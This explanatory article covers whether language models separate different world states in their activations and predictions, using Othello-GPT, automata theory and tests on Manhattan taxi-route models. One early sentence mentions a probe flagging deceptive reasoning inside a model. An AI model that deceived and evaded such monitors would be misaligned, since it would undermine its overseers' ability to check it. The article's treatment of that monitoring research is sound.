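# Whether language models represent different world states as distinct in their predictions

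## What does it mean for a model to treat two states as different?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Many texts track a changing situation. For example, a list of chess moves leads to a board position, and a list of turns leads to a street corner. The situation that a text leads to is its world state. Researchers study whether a network that receives only the text learns to encode information about the situation behind it, and whether its predictions fit that situation.

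The answers to those two questions can differ. A network's internal activity may differ reliably between two chess positions while the network predicts the same moves after both. This matters because, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out, researchers widely use classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict its behaviour, yet the information they read need not be what drives that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, gives a safety example. A classifier may flag deceptive reasoning inside a model, but researchers need a further experiment on the model's internals to learn whether the flag was a false alarm.

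Much of the wider debate is about whether language models have "world models", a term that has no single agreed definition, as Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Whether a model treats two given states as different is a narrower question, and researchers can test it wherever they know the true states, as they do in games and other small artificial worlds.

### From tokens to predictions

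A language model takes as input a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word or a piece of one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". In a model of a board game, a single token can stand for a whole move. The network is trained on next-token prediction. It outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. To generate a longer text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

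Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Both parts of a layer add their output to the vector that is already there, and this running vector at each position is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

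$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. Earlier tokens can affect that prediction only through this vector. Predictions of tokens further ahead can depend on more than this vector, because later positions can attend to earlier ones at every layer.

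A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the world state from these activations, such as whether a certain square holds a black disc. The researcher runs the model on many sequences whose true states are known, collects the activation vector $h$ at some layer, and fits a function from $h$ to the correct label without changing the model. For a linear probe, the function is $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters and $g$ turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe also works on sequences not used in training, the activations carry information about the property. Later layers may still not use that information. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation accesses.

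In an intervention, a researcher edits a model's activations during a run to see whether its predictions change accordingly. One common kind copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation swapped in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else or in several places at once.

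### Othello-GPT and the walker on a line

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two black and two white discs start on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a legal move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means placing a disc so that a row of opposing discs has the player's own colour at both ends. The player then flips all the outflanked discs. Rows can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and the rules that the software project KDE publishes state that one move can outflank discs in several directions at once. A player who cannot outflank anything forfeits the turn. When neither player can move, the game ends and the player with more discs wins.

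The legal moves in Othello depend on the colours of the discs, and every move changes some colours. In World Othello's sample game, Black opens on C4 and flips one white disc. White can now play only C3, E3 or C5.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on this game and named it Othello-GPT. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four, and a game is just the list of squares on which the players placed their discs. The model never receives a board. Its input also leaves out who made each move, which discs flipped, and which squares are neighbours. Even counting moves does not always settle whose turn it is, since with this vocabulary a forfeited turn leaves no trace in the list. (The version in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which has about 25 million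 parameters, does include a token for a pass.)

Li and colleagues trained one Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. In expert play, a move may be rare because it is illegal or merely because it is bad, and next-token training gives a model no way to tell which. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) makes this point about chess. Random games involve no strategy, so a model trained on them has only to learn which moves are legal. The model's most probable move was illegal in 0.01% of cases after training on random games and in 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation does not explain the trained models' low error rates, because when Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four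 possible opening moves from the training data, the new model's error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a much smaller world. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of at most five positions. The three tokens are left, stay and right. In the five-position version, every move is valid except left at position 1 and right at position 5. Each training sequence has 100 moves, and a program draws each move at random, with equal chances, from those valid at that point. The training set has 10 million tokens. Again, the model gets only the moves. The state is a single number, the walker's position, which equals the number of rights minus the number of lefts, plus one.

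### Internal and predictive distinctions

Suppose two sequences lead to different states. A model makes an internal distinction between the states if they can be told apart from its activations. It makes a predictive distinction if its predictions after the two sequences differ, either for the next token or for longer continuations.

A difference in activations is weak evidence that a model represents two states as different, because almost any two sequences produce different activations, whether or not their states differ. The difference has to follow the state across many sequences, well enough that it can be used to sort new sequences by state.

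An Othello model can distinguish two states in both its activations and its predictions. Its activations differ depending on whether E6 holds a black or a white disc, and where that colour decides whether a move is legal, the probability of the move differs too. However, the difference in activations does not necessarily cause the difference in probability. In most of the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained, the board that a probe extracted had no causal role in predicting the next token.

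A model can also distinguish two states internally and still predict the same thing for both, often correctly. If the only empty square on an Othello board is a corner, whether a player may move there depends on the discs in the corner's row, column and diagonal, and not on the colours of the other 42 discs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls features like those colours useless for next-token prediction, meaning that an optimal predictor of the next token could do without them. Transformers often encode them anyway. In the even simpler case of the walker, all three moves are valid and equally likely at positions 2, 3 and 4, so a perfect next-token predictor gives the same output at each, whatever its activations contain. The difference shows only in longer continuations, since two lefts in a row are valid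 from position 3 but not from position 2.

Sometimes, though, a model makes the same prediction for two states when it should make different ones. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a language model output the wrong answer from among several candidates. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer on about 74% of those trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Similarly, a game-playing model might predict an illegal move even though a probe reads the board correctly.

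If a model's predictions differ between two states, its internal activations must differ too, because the next-token probabilities are a function of the last residual-stream vector. A researcher's probe can still fail to find the difference. For example, a model might keep making legal moves while every attempt to decode the board fails, perhaps because the activations encode which moves are legal and not the colour of each square. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports something similar in a language model, which chose competently between two actions while a probe for the information behind the choice did no better than simple baselines. A follow-up test found that the experiment's design had made the probe insensitive to the identity of the labels, so its failure did not prove that the model lacked an internal representation. A failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent,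 much weaker than the evidence for its presence from a probe that succeeds against good controls.

Finally, a model may neither encode the difference between two states nor predict differently in them, and still look competent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is valid as long as its column has room. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 encodes nothing about the board. Yet if the columns are 1,000 discs high, it predicts a valid next move in more than 99% of states.

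### Merging and splitting

A model can misrepresent the true states by treating two different states as the same, or by treating a single state as two when it is reached by two routes.

A model that merges the walker's state after two rights (position 3) with its state after three (position 4) makes no mistake on the next token. But two more rights take the walker from position 3 to the end of the line, while from position 4 they would take it off the end. Since the model treats the two positions alike, it must either allow an invalid route or rule out a valid one. Merging two states is an error only if some continuation is valid from one but not the other.

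A model can split a state because different move sequences can lead to the same state. From the standard Othello opening position, the sequences F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 and F5 D6 C4 D3 C3 produce the same board, with White to move. The only difference is the order in which Black plays C3 and C4, so the same continuations are legal after both sequences. A model that allows a continuation after one sequence and excludes it after the other has split the state. A network whose only input is the move sequence can easily make this mistake, because nothing in the tokens marks the two sequences as equivalent.

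The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues has a test for each error. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both, which catches splitting. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks that the model finds the continuations that separate them, which catches merging. Neither test is much use alone, because a model can avoid one error by making the other. The Connect-4 model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 passes the compression test because it merges all states. A model that treated every sequence as a separate state would never merge any, but it would fail the compression test everywhere.

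The two errors also mean different things inside the network. If two routes to the same board produce different activations, that isn't necessarily a defect, since the model may store the order of the moves alongside the position and still predict the same continuations. But if the activations don't distinguish two states, no later prediction can.

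## When should two states lead to different predictions?

Automata theory, the mathematics of machines with a finite number of states, defines exactly when merging two states is an error. It also limits how far ahead one may have to look for a continuation that tells them apart.

### Finite automata and the Myhill–Nerode theorem

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence one token at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. It has five parts, $W = (Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$. $Q$ is the set of states and $\Sigma$ is the set of tokens. The transition function $\delta$ gives the next state for each current state and token. The machine starts in $q_0$ and accepts a sequence if it is in a state in $F$ after the last token.

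Vafa and colleagues (2024) describe games and street maps in this way. Any invalid token leads to a single rejecting state, $q_{\text{reject}}$, and no token leads out of it. All other states are accepting. The walker on a line of five positions is an automaton with six states: the five positions and $q_{\text{reject}}$. Its start state is 1, and $\delta(3, \text{left}) = 2$, while $\delta(1, \text{left}) = q_{\text{reject}}$. Othello is also a finite automaton, though an enormous one, because each state is a board together with the player to move, and there are finitely many such pairs.

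Let $L$ be the set of all valid sequences. Two sequences $x$ and $y$ are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both:

$$x \sim y \iff \text{for every } z \in \Sigma^*: \; (xz \in L \iff yz \in L).$$

Here $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of tokens. If $x$ and $y$ are not equivalent, there is a $z$ that is valid after one of them and invalid after the other, which makes it a distinguishing continuation. Equivalence sorts all sequences into classes. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, states that some finite automaton accepts exactly the sequences in $L$ if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class. If $L(q)$ is the set of continuations valid from state $q$, then in the smallest automaton

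$$q_1 \neq q_2 \implies L(q_1) \neq L(q_2).$$

In *Notes on State Minimization*, Trevisan and Williams (2017) prove that the smallest automaton for $L$ has one state per class. If an automaton is in the same state after $x$ and after $y$, it is also in the same state after $xz$ and $yz$ for any $z$, so it accepts both or neither. Sequences with a distinguishing continuation therefore need different states, and an automaton for $L$ needs at least one state per class. To show that this many states is enough, they build an automaton whose states are the classes, in which the token $a$ leads from the class of $x$ to the class of $xa$. This rule is consistent because if $x$ and $y$ have the same continuations, so do $xa$ and $ya$.

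In a world with fixed rules, two states should lead to different predictions exactly when they have a distinguishing continuation. Boards that look different may not have one. For example, two finished games of Othello, one won by Black and the other by White, both allow no further moves. Their legal continuations are the same, so a model does not need to distinguish them to predict moves correctly.

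Trevisan and Williams also describe a procedure for finding which states need separating. It starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Each round splits any group in which some token sends two members to different groups. After $k$ rounds, two states are in the same group if and only if no continuation of $k$ tokens or fewer separates them. For the walker, the first round splits off position 1, where left is invalid, and position 5, where right is invalid. Positions 2, 3 and 4 stay together. In the second round, left leads from position 2 to position 1, and right leads from position 4 to position 5. Positions 1 and 5 now have their own groups, so positions 2, 3 and 4 are split into three separate groups.

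Every round either creates a new group or ends the procedure. The procedure starts with two groups and can't end with more groups than states, so an automaton with $n$ states needs at most $n-2$ rounds that split a group. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the corresponding bound: if two states have any distinguishing continuation, they have one of at most $n-2$ tokens. For the walker's six states the bound is four moves, though two are enough. Larger worlds can require more moves. On a line of 1,000 positions, the same sequences of up to 499 moves are valid from positions 500 and 501, so telling them apart takes 500 moves in one direction.

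### Next-token classes, interiors and boundaries

Positions 2, 3 and 4 form a next-token class, a set of states that allow exactly the same next tokens. Vafa and colleagues introduced this grouping in a 2025 paper and noted that it also applies to Othello, where two different boards can have the same legal moves.

Next-token classes are not enough to run the automaton, because the current class and the next token don't always determine the next class. From the middle class, a move to the left takes the walker to position 1 if it was at 2, but leaves it in the middle class if it was at 3 or 4. In the Myhill–Nerode construction, the current state and the next token always determine the next state. A model that kept only the next-token class would get the next move right but could get the one after wrong.

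For any pair of states, the 2024 paper divides continuations according to whether they separate the pair. The interior is the set of continuations valid from both:

$$\mathrm{MNI}(q_1, q_2) = L(q_1) \cap L(q_2).$$

The boundary is the set of continuations that are valid from $q_1$ and invalid from $q_2$, and that do not separate the two states before their last token:

$$\mathrm{MNB}(q_1, q_2) = \{a_1 \dots a_k \in L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2) : a_1 \dots a_j \in \mathrm{MNI}(q_1, q_2) \text{ for all } 1 \le j < k\}.$$

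Of the nine possible sequences of two moves, eight are valid from both position 2 and position 3, so they belong to the interior of the pair. The ninth, "left, left", is valid from 3 but not from 2, so it belongs to the boundary $\mathrm{MNB}(3, 2)$. Longer sequences such as "left, stay, left" also belong to this boundary. The order of the pair matters, because $\mathrm{MNB}(2, 3)$ contains sequences that are valid from 2 but not from 3. The shortest is "right, right, right", which takes the walker from 2 to the end of the line but would take it from 3 past the end.

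A large interior lets a model score well without separating the states. At the extreme, a model that always predicts "stay" on the line gets a perfect score on the common test of whether a model's most probable next token is valid, because staying is valid at every position. Yet it encodes nothing about where the walker is. Even a model that guessed uniformly among the three moves would make a valid prediction about 90% of the time. In the long run, a random walker spends 4/13 of its time at the two ends, where one of the three moves is invalid, and every move is valid elsewhere. Othello is harder for a model that ignores the state, because no square can be played twice and so no constant prediction stays legal. Othello-GPT's low error rate is therefore better evidence than the same rate would be on the line, though it doesn't show that the model separates boards with the same legal moves.

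For the variant of Connect-4 with 1,000-disc columns, which the 2024 paper calls cumulative Connect-4, one can work out where the uniform guesser's score of more than 99% comes from. The state is just the number of discs in each of the seven columns. With columns $n$ discs high there are $(n+1)^7$ states, of which $n^7$ have no full column, and in all of those every move is valid. The share of states in which a uniform guesser cannot go wrong is therefore

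$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7,$$

which is 99.3% for $n = 1000$. For columns of six discs, as in the ordinary game, it is only 34%, although the guesser is the same.

In this game, the boundary between two states can be many moves away. Suppose each column can hold $n$ discs. If every column on two boards holds fewer than $k$ discs, both boards allow the same continuations for the next $n-k$ moves. With 1,000-disc columns, two boards with fewer than 100 discs in each column are therefore indistinguishable for 900 moves. Vafa and colleagues also draw two smaller boards that have the same valid next moves. The shortest boundary sequence for these boards has four moves, and the longest has 30.

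### Exact prediction and nearly exact prediction

It might seem to follow that next-token predictions can never show whether a model has the right states. In fact they can, if they are right everywhere. Let $m(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model gives to token $a$ after sequence $s$. The model makes exact next-token predictions if, for every sequence $s$ that leads to a valid state $q$, and for every token $a$,

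$$m(a \mid s) > 0 \iff \delta(q, a) \neq q_{\text{reject}}.$$

The model recovers the automaton if, after every such sequence, it assigns positive probability to exactly the continuations in $L(q)$. Vafa and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent.

One direction is immediate, since a single token is also a continuation. For the other, let $s$ be a sequence that leads to state $q$, and let $a_1 \dots a_k$ be any continuation. If the continuation is valid from $q$, each of its tokens is valid in the state before it, because the automaton can never leave $q_{\text{reject}}$. Exact prediction then gives every token a positive probability, so the model can generate the whole continuation. If the continuation is invalid, one of its tokens is the first to lead to $q_{\text{reject}}$. The sequence before that token leads to a valid state, so exact prediction gives the token a probability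 of zero, and the model cannot generate the continuation.

The proof works because states that don't differ in the next token differ in some later one. For instance, a model that merges the walker's positions 3 and 4 must be wrong about the next token after some longer sequence, which the condition includes because it covers all sequences.

A real test covers only a sample of sequences and reports an average. A model that treats different states as the same makes mistakes where the difference affects what can come next, and those places may be a tiny part of the sample. In cumulative Connect-4, the board affects which moves are valid only when some column is full, which is the case in 0.7% of states. A model that ignores the board would therefore score 99.3%. A high next-token score is informative only when compared with the score of a model that ignores the state.

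Small error rates also add up over a long sequence. In cumulative Connect-4, the uniform guesser is valid in more than 99% of states, but it almost never produces a valid game when it plays all 7,000 moves by itself. To make no invalid move, it must choose each column exactly 1,000 times, and the probability of that is about one in 94 billion.

The equivalence depends on which tokens have a probability of exactly zero, but trained networks give every token some probability. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold and count tokens above it as allowed. The condition also concerns only which tokens are possible, so a model could satisfy it while giving valid moves quite wrong probabilities.

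*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines closeness over longer stretches in a way that takes probabilities into account. In its definition, a test takes a document and a position in it and outputs 0 or 1, depending on whether the next $k$ tokens seem to come from the training distribution. A model is $\epsilon$-indistinguishable from that distribution if no test below a given size can separate the two with an advantage greater than $\epsilon$. The always-stay model fails badly by this standard even for $k = 1$, because a test can check whether the next token is a move other than "stay". But as with the other averages, a model can have a small $\epsilon$ and still make serious mistakes in rare states.

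### When the world is random

On the line and in Othello, the moves so far determine the state. In many other processes, an observer can only work out how probable each state is from what has happened so far. Two states may also allow the same tokens but lead to different probabilities for them.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use hidden Markov models to study this. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. For each token $x$ there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, if it is in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens has a belief state, a row vector $\eta$ with one probability for each hidden state. After token $x$ the new belief state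 is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator gives the probability of each hidden state together with the token $x$. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, so it is also the observer's prediction for the next token.

Their simplest example is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. In state $S_0$ it emits 0 and moves to $S_1$. In $S_1$ it emits 1 and moves to $S_R$. In $S_R$ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to $S_0$. With the states in the order $S_0, S_1, S_R$, the matrices are

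$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An observer who joins at an unknown moment starts with equal probabilities, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. Suppose the first token is 1. Multiplying by $T^{(1)}$ gives $(\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13)$, and dividing by the sum, $\tfrac12$, gives the new belief state, $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23)$. If the next token is 0, multiplying by $T^{(0)}$ gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$, and dividing by the sum, $\tfrac23$, gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The observer cannot tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed 0 that follows it. If the first two tokens are instead "01", the observer knows that the process is now in $S_R$. The 0 can't have been the random bit, because a fixed 0 would have come next, so "01" must be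 the fixed pair.

| Tokens seen | Belief state ($S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$) | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in all three cases, but the probabilities for the token after it differ. After "01", the process emits a random bit and then always a 0. After "10", the process is equally likely to be in $S_0$ or $S_1$. One step later it is equally likely to be in $S_1$, which never emits 0, or $S_R$, which emits 0 half of the time, so the probability of a 0 at that step is 1/4. A model could give the ideal next-token prediction in all three cases without distinguishing them in its output, but Shai and colleagues found that transformers trained on a related process, where different belief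 states also give the same next-token prediction, represent those states differently in their activations.

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines causal states, the counterpart of the Myhill–Nerode classes for random processes. Two histories belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities to futures of every length. As with automata, one can build the classes in rounds. The first round groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next token, and later rounds split these groups according to the next two tokens, the next three, and so on. The empty history, "10" and "01" start in the same group and separate in the second round.

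Two histories can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the whole future. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* points out that grouping such histories together would predict the next symbol as well as keeping them separate, and would take less information to store.

Comparing the probabilities at each future position separately can also miss a difference between two states. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that produces DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA with equal probability. After either D or S, the second token is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. But the two tokens are always the same after D and always different after S, so "AA" is a distinguishing continuation that comparing single positions would not reveal. The paper uses this example to prove that a model trained to predict several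 future tokens, each on its own, need not store the difference between D and S when it reads them.

### When the history matters beyond the state

So far, two sequences that lead to the same state have always called for the same predictions. In data from real people, that depends on what counts as the state. In chess, the positions of the pieces don't fully determine even the legal moves, since a player whose king has moved may not castle later, even if the king is back on its original square. The probabilities of moves can depend on much more. A beginner and a grandmaster who reach the same position have the same legal moves, but are not equally likely to play each one.

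*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives its model this information openly. The model predicts human moves from the sequence of moves so far and from the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. It has one learned vector for weak play and one for strong play, and represents a player with rating $k$ by mixing them:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

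The model is supposed to predict different moves for different players on the same board. A player rated 500 gets only the weak vector, a player rated 3000 gets only the strong one, and a player rated 1750 gets an equal mixture of the two.

A model that receives only the moves can still infer something about skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. A linear probe on the 16-layer model's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 69.3%. Karvonen then took the difference between the model's average activations in games by strong players and in games by weak ones, and added this "skill vector" to the activations while the model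 played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. (A second version of the vector came from the probe.)

From the normal starting position, adding a skill vector raised the model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. Adding it helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after so many random moves the model predicts the rest of the game as if weak players were playing it. If so, its poor play was partly a reasonable prediction, and a model could play the same board well after a sensible opening and badly after a random one even if it represented the board correctly both times.

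A model can infer the players' skill from earlier moves, which complicates any test for splitting, the error of treating one state as two. If a researcher compares the probabilities of next moves after two routes to the same board, a correct inference about skill will look like splitting. Comparing only which moves the model allows avoids most of the problem, since skill doesn't change the rules. But if a move counts as allowed when its probability is above a threshold, a legal blunder may still count as allowed after a beginner's game but not after an expert's.

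Another remedy is to include the extra information in the state. For taxi routes in Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues (2024) define the state as the current intersection and the destination, because a route may end only at its destination. With 4,580 intersections, that makes about 21 million states. A player's skill is harder to include because it can't be inferred from the moves with certainty. The cleanest solution is to generate the data at random. In Othello games made of random legal moves, skill plays no role, and the earlier moves don't help predict what comes next once the board and whose turn it is are known.

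### Re-reading the sequence and holding a state

An automaton carries only its state from one step to the next. A recurrent neural network is similar, because it passes a vector of fixed size from each token to the next. If two sequences produce the same vector, the network will make the same predictions after both as long as the same tokens follow. A transformer doesn't have this bottleneck. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that its memory grows with the sequence and that attention can look up past tokens when they become useful, so it doesn't have to compress the history into a state at every position.

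Hu and colleagues prove that perfect next-token prediction doesn't require this compression, using an example with two sequences, ACA and BCB, each with probability 1/2. The token after the first A or B is always C, so a perfect predictor can have the same final vector after both, say $(-1, 1)$, from which its output step predicts C. It can then have the vector $(1, -1)$ after AC, from which it predicts A, and $(1, 1)$ after BC, from which it predicts B.

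A transformer can make different later predictions for two sequences even when the final vector at the first position is the same for both. The lower layers at that position still contain information about which token was there, and the next position can attend to them. Activations that don't distinguish two states can't support different predictions later, but this principle applies only to the activations at all layers and positions taken together. A researcher who finds no difference in the final vector at one position therefore hasn't shown that the model will treat the two sequences alike from then on.

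A researcher could make the same mistake with the walker. Imagine a transformer that recounts all the lefts and rights at every step, and uses the result only to check whether the walker has reached an end of the line. Its final vector might be identical at positions 2, 3 and 4. It would still make exact next-token predictions after every sequence, and so would recover the whole automaton in the sense of the 2024 paper. Because that kind of recovery is defined by the model's outputs, it doesn't show whether the model stores the state anywhere as a single value or works out what it needs each time.

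Teoh and colleagues identify two conditions that together ensure the final vector contains everything about the past that is useful for predicting the future. The vector must give the right probabilities for the next token, and the vector together with the next token must determine the next vector. One can then choose a token, update the vector, and repeat until the end of the sequence without looking back at the earlier tokens. Ordinary next-token training optimizes for only the first condition. The predictor for ACA and BCB meets that condition but fails the second, because the vector $(-1, 1)$ and the token C can lead to either of two vectors. The walker's next-token classes also fail the second condition, because the middle class and a move to the left can lead to either of two classes.

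## How can a model's outputs show whether it keeps states apart?

A researcher can look for merging and splitting without examining the model's internals. Vafa and colleagues (2024) turned the Myhill–Nerode boundary into two tests that need only the rules of the world and the model's token probabilities, so the tests work for any kind of network.

### The compression and distinction tests

Both tests begin with a pair of states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. In the compression test they are the same state, and in the distinction test they are different. The researcher picks a sequence that leads to each one. These two sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are the prefixes that the model reads. The researcher also sets a threshold $\epsilon$. After a prefix $s$, the model allows a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above the threshold:

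$$L^m(s) = \{a_1 \dots a_k : m(a_j \mid s\,a_1 \dots a_{j-1}) > \epsilon \text{ for all } 1 \le j \le k\}.$$

Because the threshold applies to one token at a time, a model can allow a long continuation whose total probability is tiny.

The model's own boundary consists of the continuations that it allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, leaving out any that separate the two prefixes before their last token:

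$$\mathrm{MNB}^m(s_1, s_2) = \{a_1 \dots a_k \in L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2) : a_1 \dots a_j \in L^m(s_1) \cap L^m(s_2) \text{ for all } 1 \le j < k\}.$$

Two ratios compare this boundary with the true one. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really separates the two states:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\mathrm{MNB}(q_1,q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|\mathrm{MNB}(q_1,q_2)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\mathrm{MNB}^m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|\mathrm{MNB}^m(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

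Distinction recall and distinction precision are the averages of these ratios over many pairs of different states. A model that merges states has low recall. In the compression test, the true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined and precision is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if the model allows some continuation after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and 1 by convention otherwise. Compression precision is the average of these values.

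On the five-position line, the walker reaches position 3 by "right, right" and position 2 by "right, stay". Among continuations of up to three moves, the true boundary has three members: "left, left", "stay, left, left" and "left, stay, left". All three are valid from position 3, but from position 2 each becomes invalid at its last move. Suppose a model tracks the walker's position but forbids a left at position 1 only if the previous move was also a left. After "right, right" it correctly allows all three sequences. After "right, stay" it forbids the first two but allows "left, stay, left", because the walker paused at position 1 before the last move. Its recall for this pair is therefore 2/3. The model's own boundary contains only the two sequences it forbids after "right, stay", and both are in the true boundary, so its precision is 1.

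The same model can fail the compression test. "Right, left, stay" and "right, stay, left" both lead to position 1, but the model allows a left after the first and forbids it after the second. Its compression precision for this pair is 0. If the researcher swaps the two prefixes, the score is 1, because the model allows every move after "right, left, stay" that it allows after "right, stay, left". Next-token validity hardly reveals the fault, since about 97% of the model's moves are valid in the long run if it splits its probability evenly among the moves it allows.

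Nobody can list a real transformer's whole boundary, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first prefix, using only tokens above the threshold. The pair fails if any of those tokens falls below the threshold after the second prefix. More samples can only reveal more failures, so the score is an upper bound. For one of their models, the score fell from 0.14 with 10 samples to 0.10 with 30. For distinction recall on street routes, they find the true boundary by checking all continuations of five tokens.

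A model can have a compression score of 0.50 even if its predictions conflict far less than half of the time. Thirty continuations of 50 tokens give each pair 1,500 chances to fail. If each token were equally likely to cause a failure, a conflict on about one token in 2,200 would be enough to fail half of the pairs.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used records of taxi rides in Manhattan from early 2014. They matched the start and end of each ride to the nearest intersection on a map with 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as north or south-west, and a token that marks the end.

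The taxi records don't include routes, so the researchers generated their own in three ways. The first training set contains the shortest path for each ride, which gives 2.9 million sequences. For the second, they imitated traffic by making 50 versions of the map with randomly altered street lengths and found the shortest paths in each, for a total of 31 million sequences. The third set contains 91 million random walks of up to 100 moves, generated without the taxi records. Each walk's final intersection is its stated destination.

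On each set they trained two transformers, with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and analysed whichever did better on held-out rides. That was the small model for shortest paths and the large one for the other two sets. Given origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

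The next table gives the results with a 1% threshold. The location probe is a linear probe that reads the current intersection from the last layer.

| Training data | Top next turn is legal | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
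| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models differ little in the first two columns but sharply in the last three. The random-walk model almost never merges two states, but on half of the compression pairs it allows a continuation after one route and not after the other. The other two models seem to make both errors. However, the study drew the pairs for the distinction test at random from all combinations of intersection and destination, so a high average on this test is weak evidence that a model distinguishes states that closely resemble each other.

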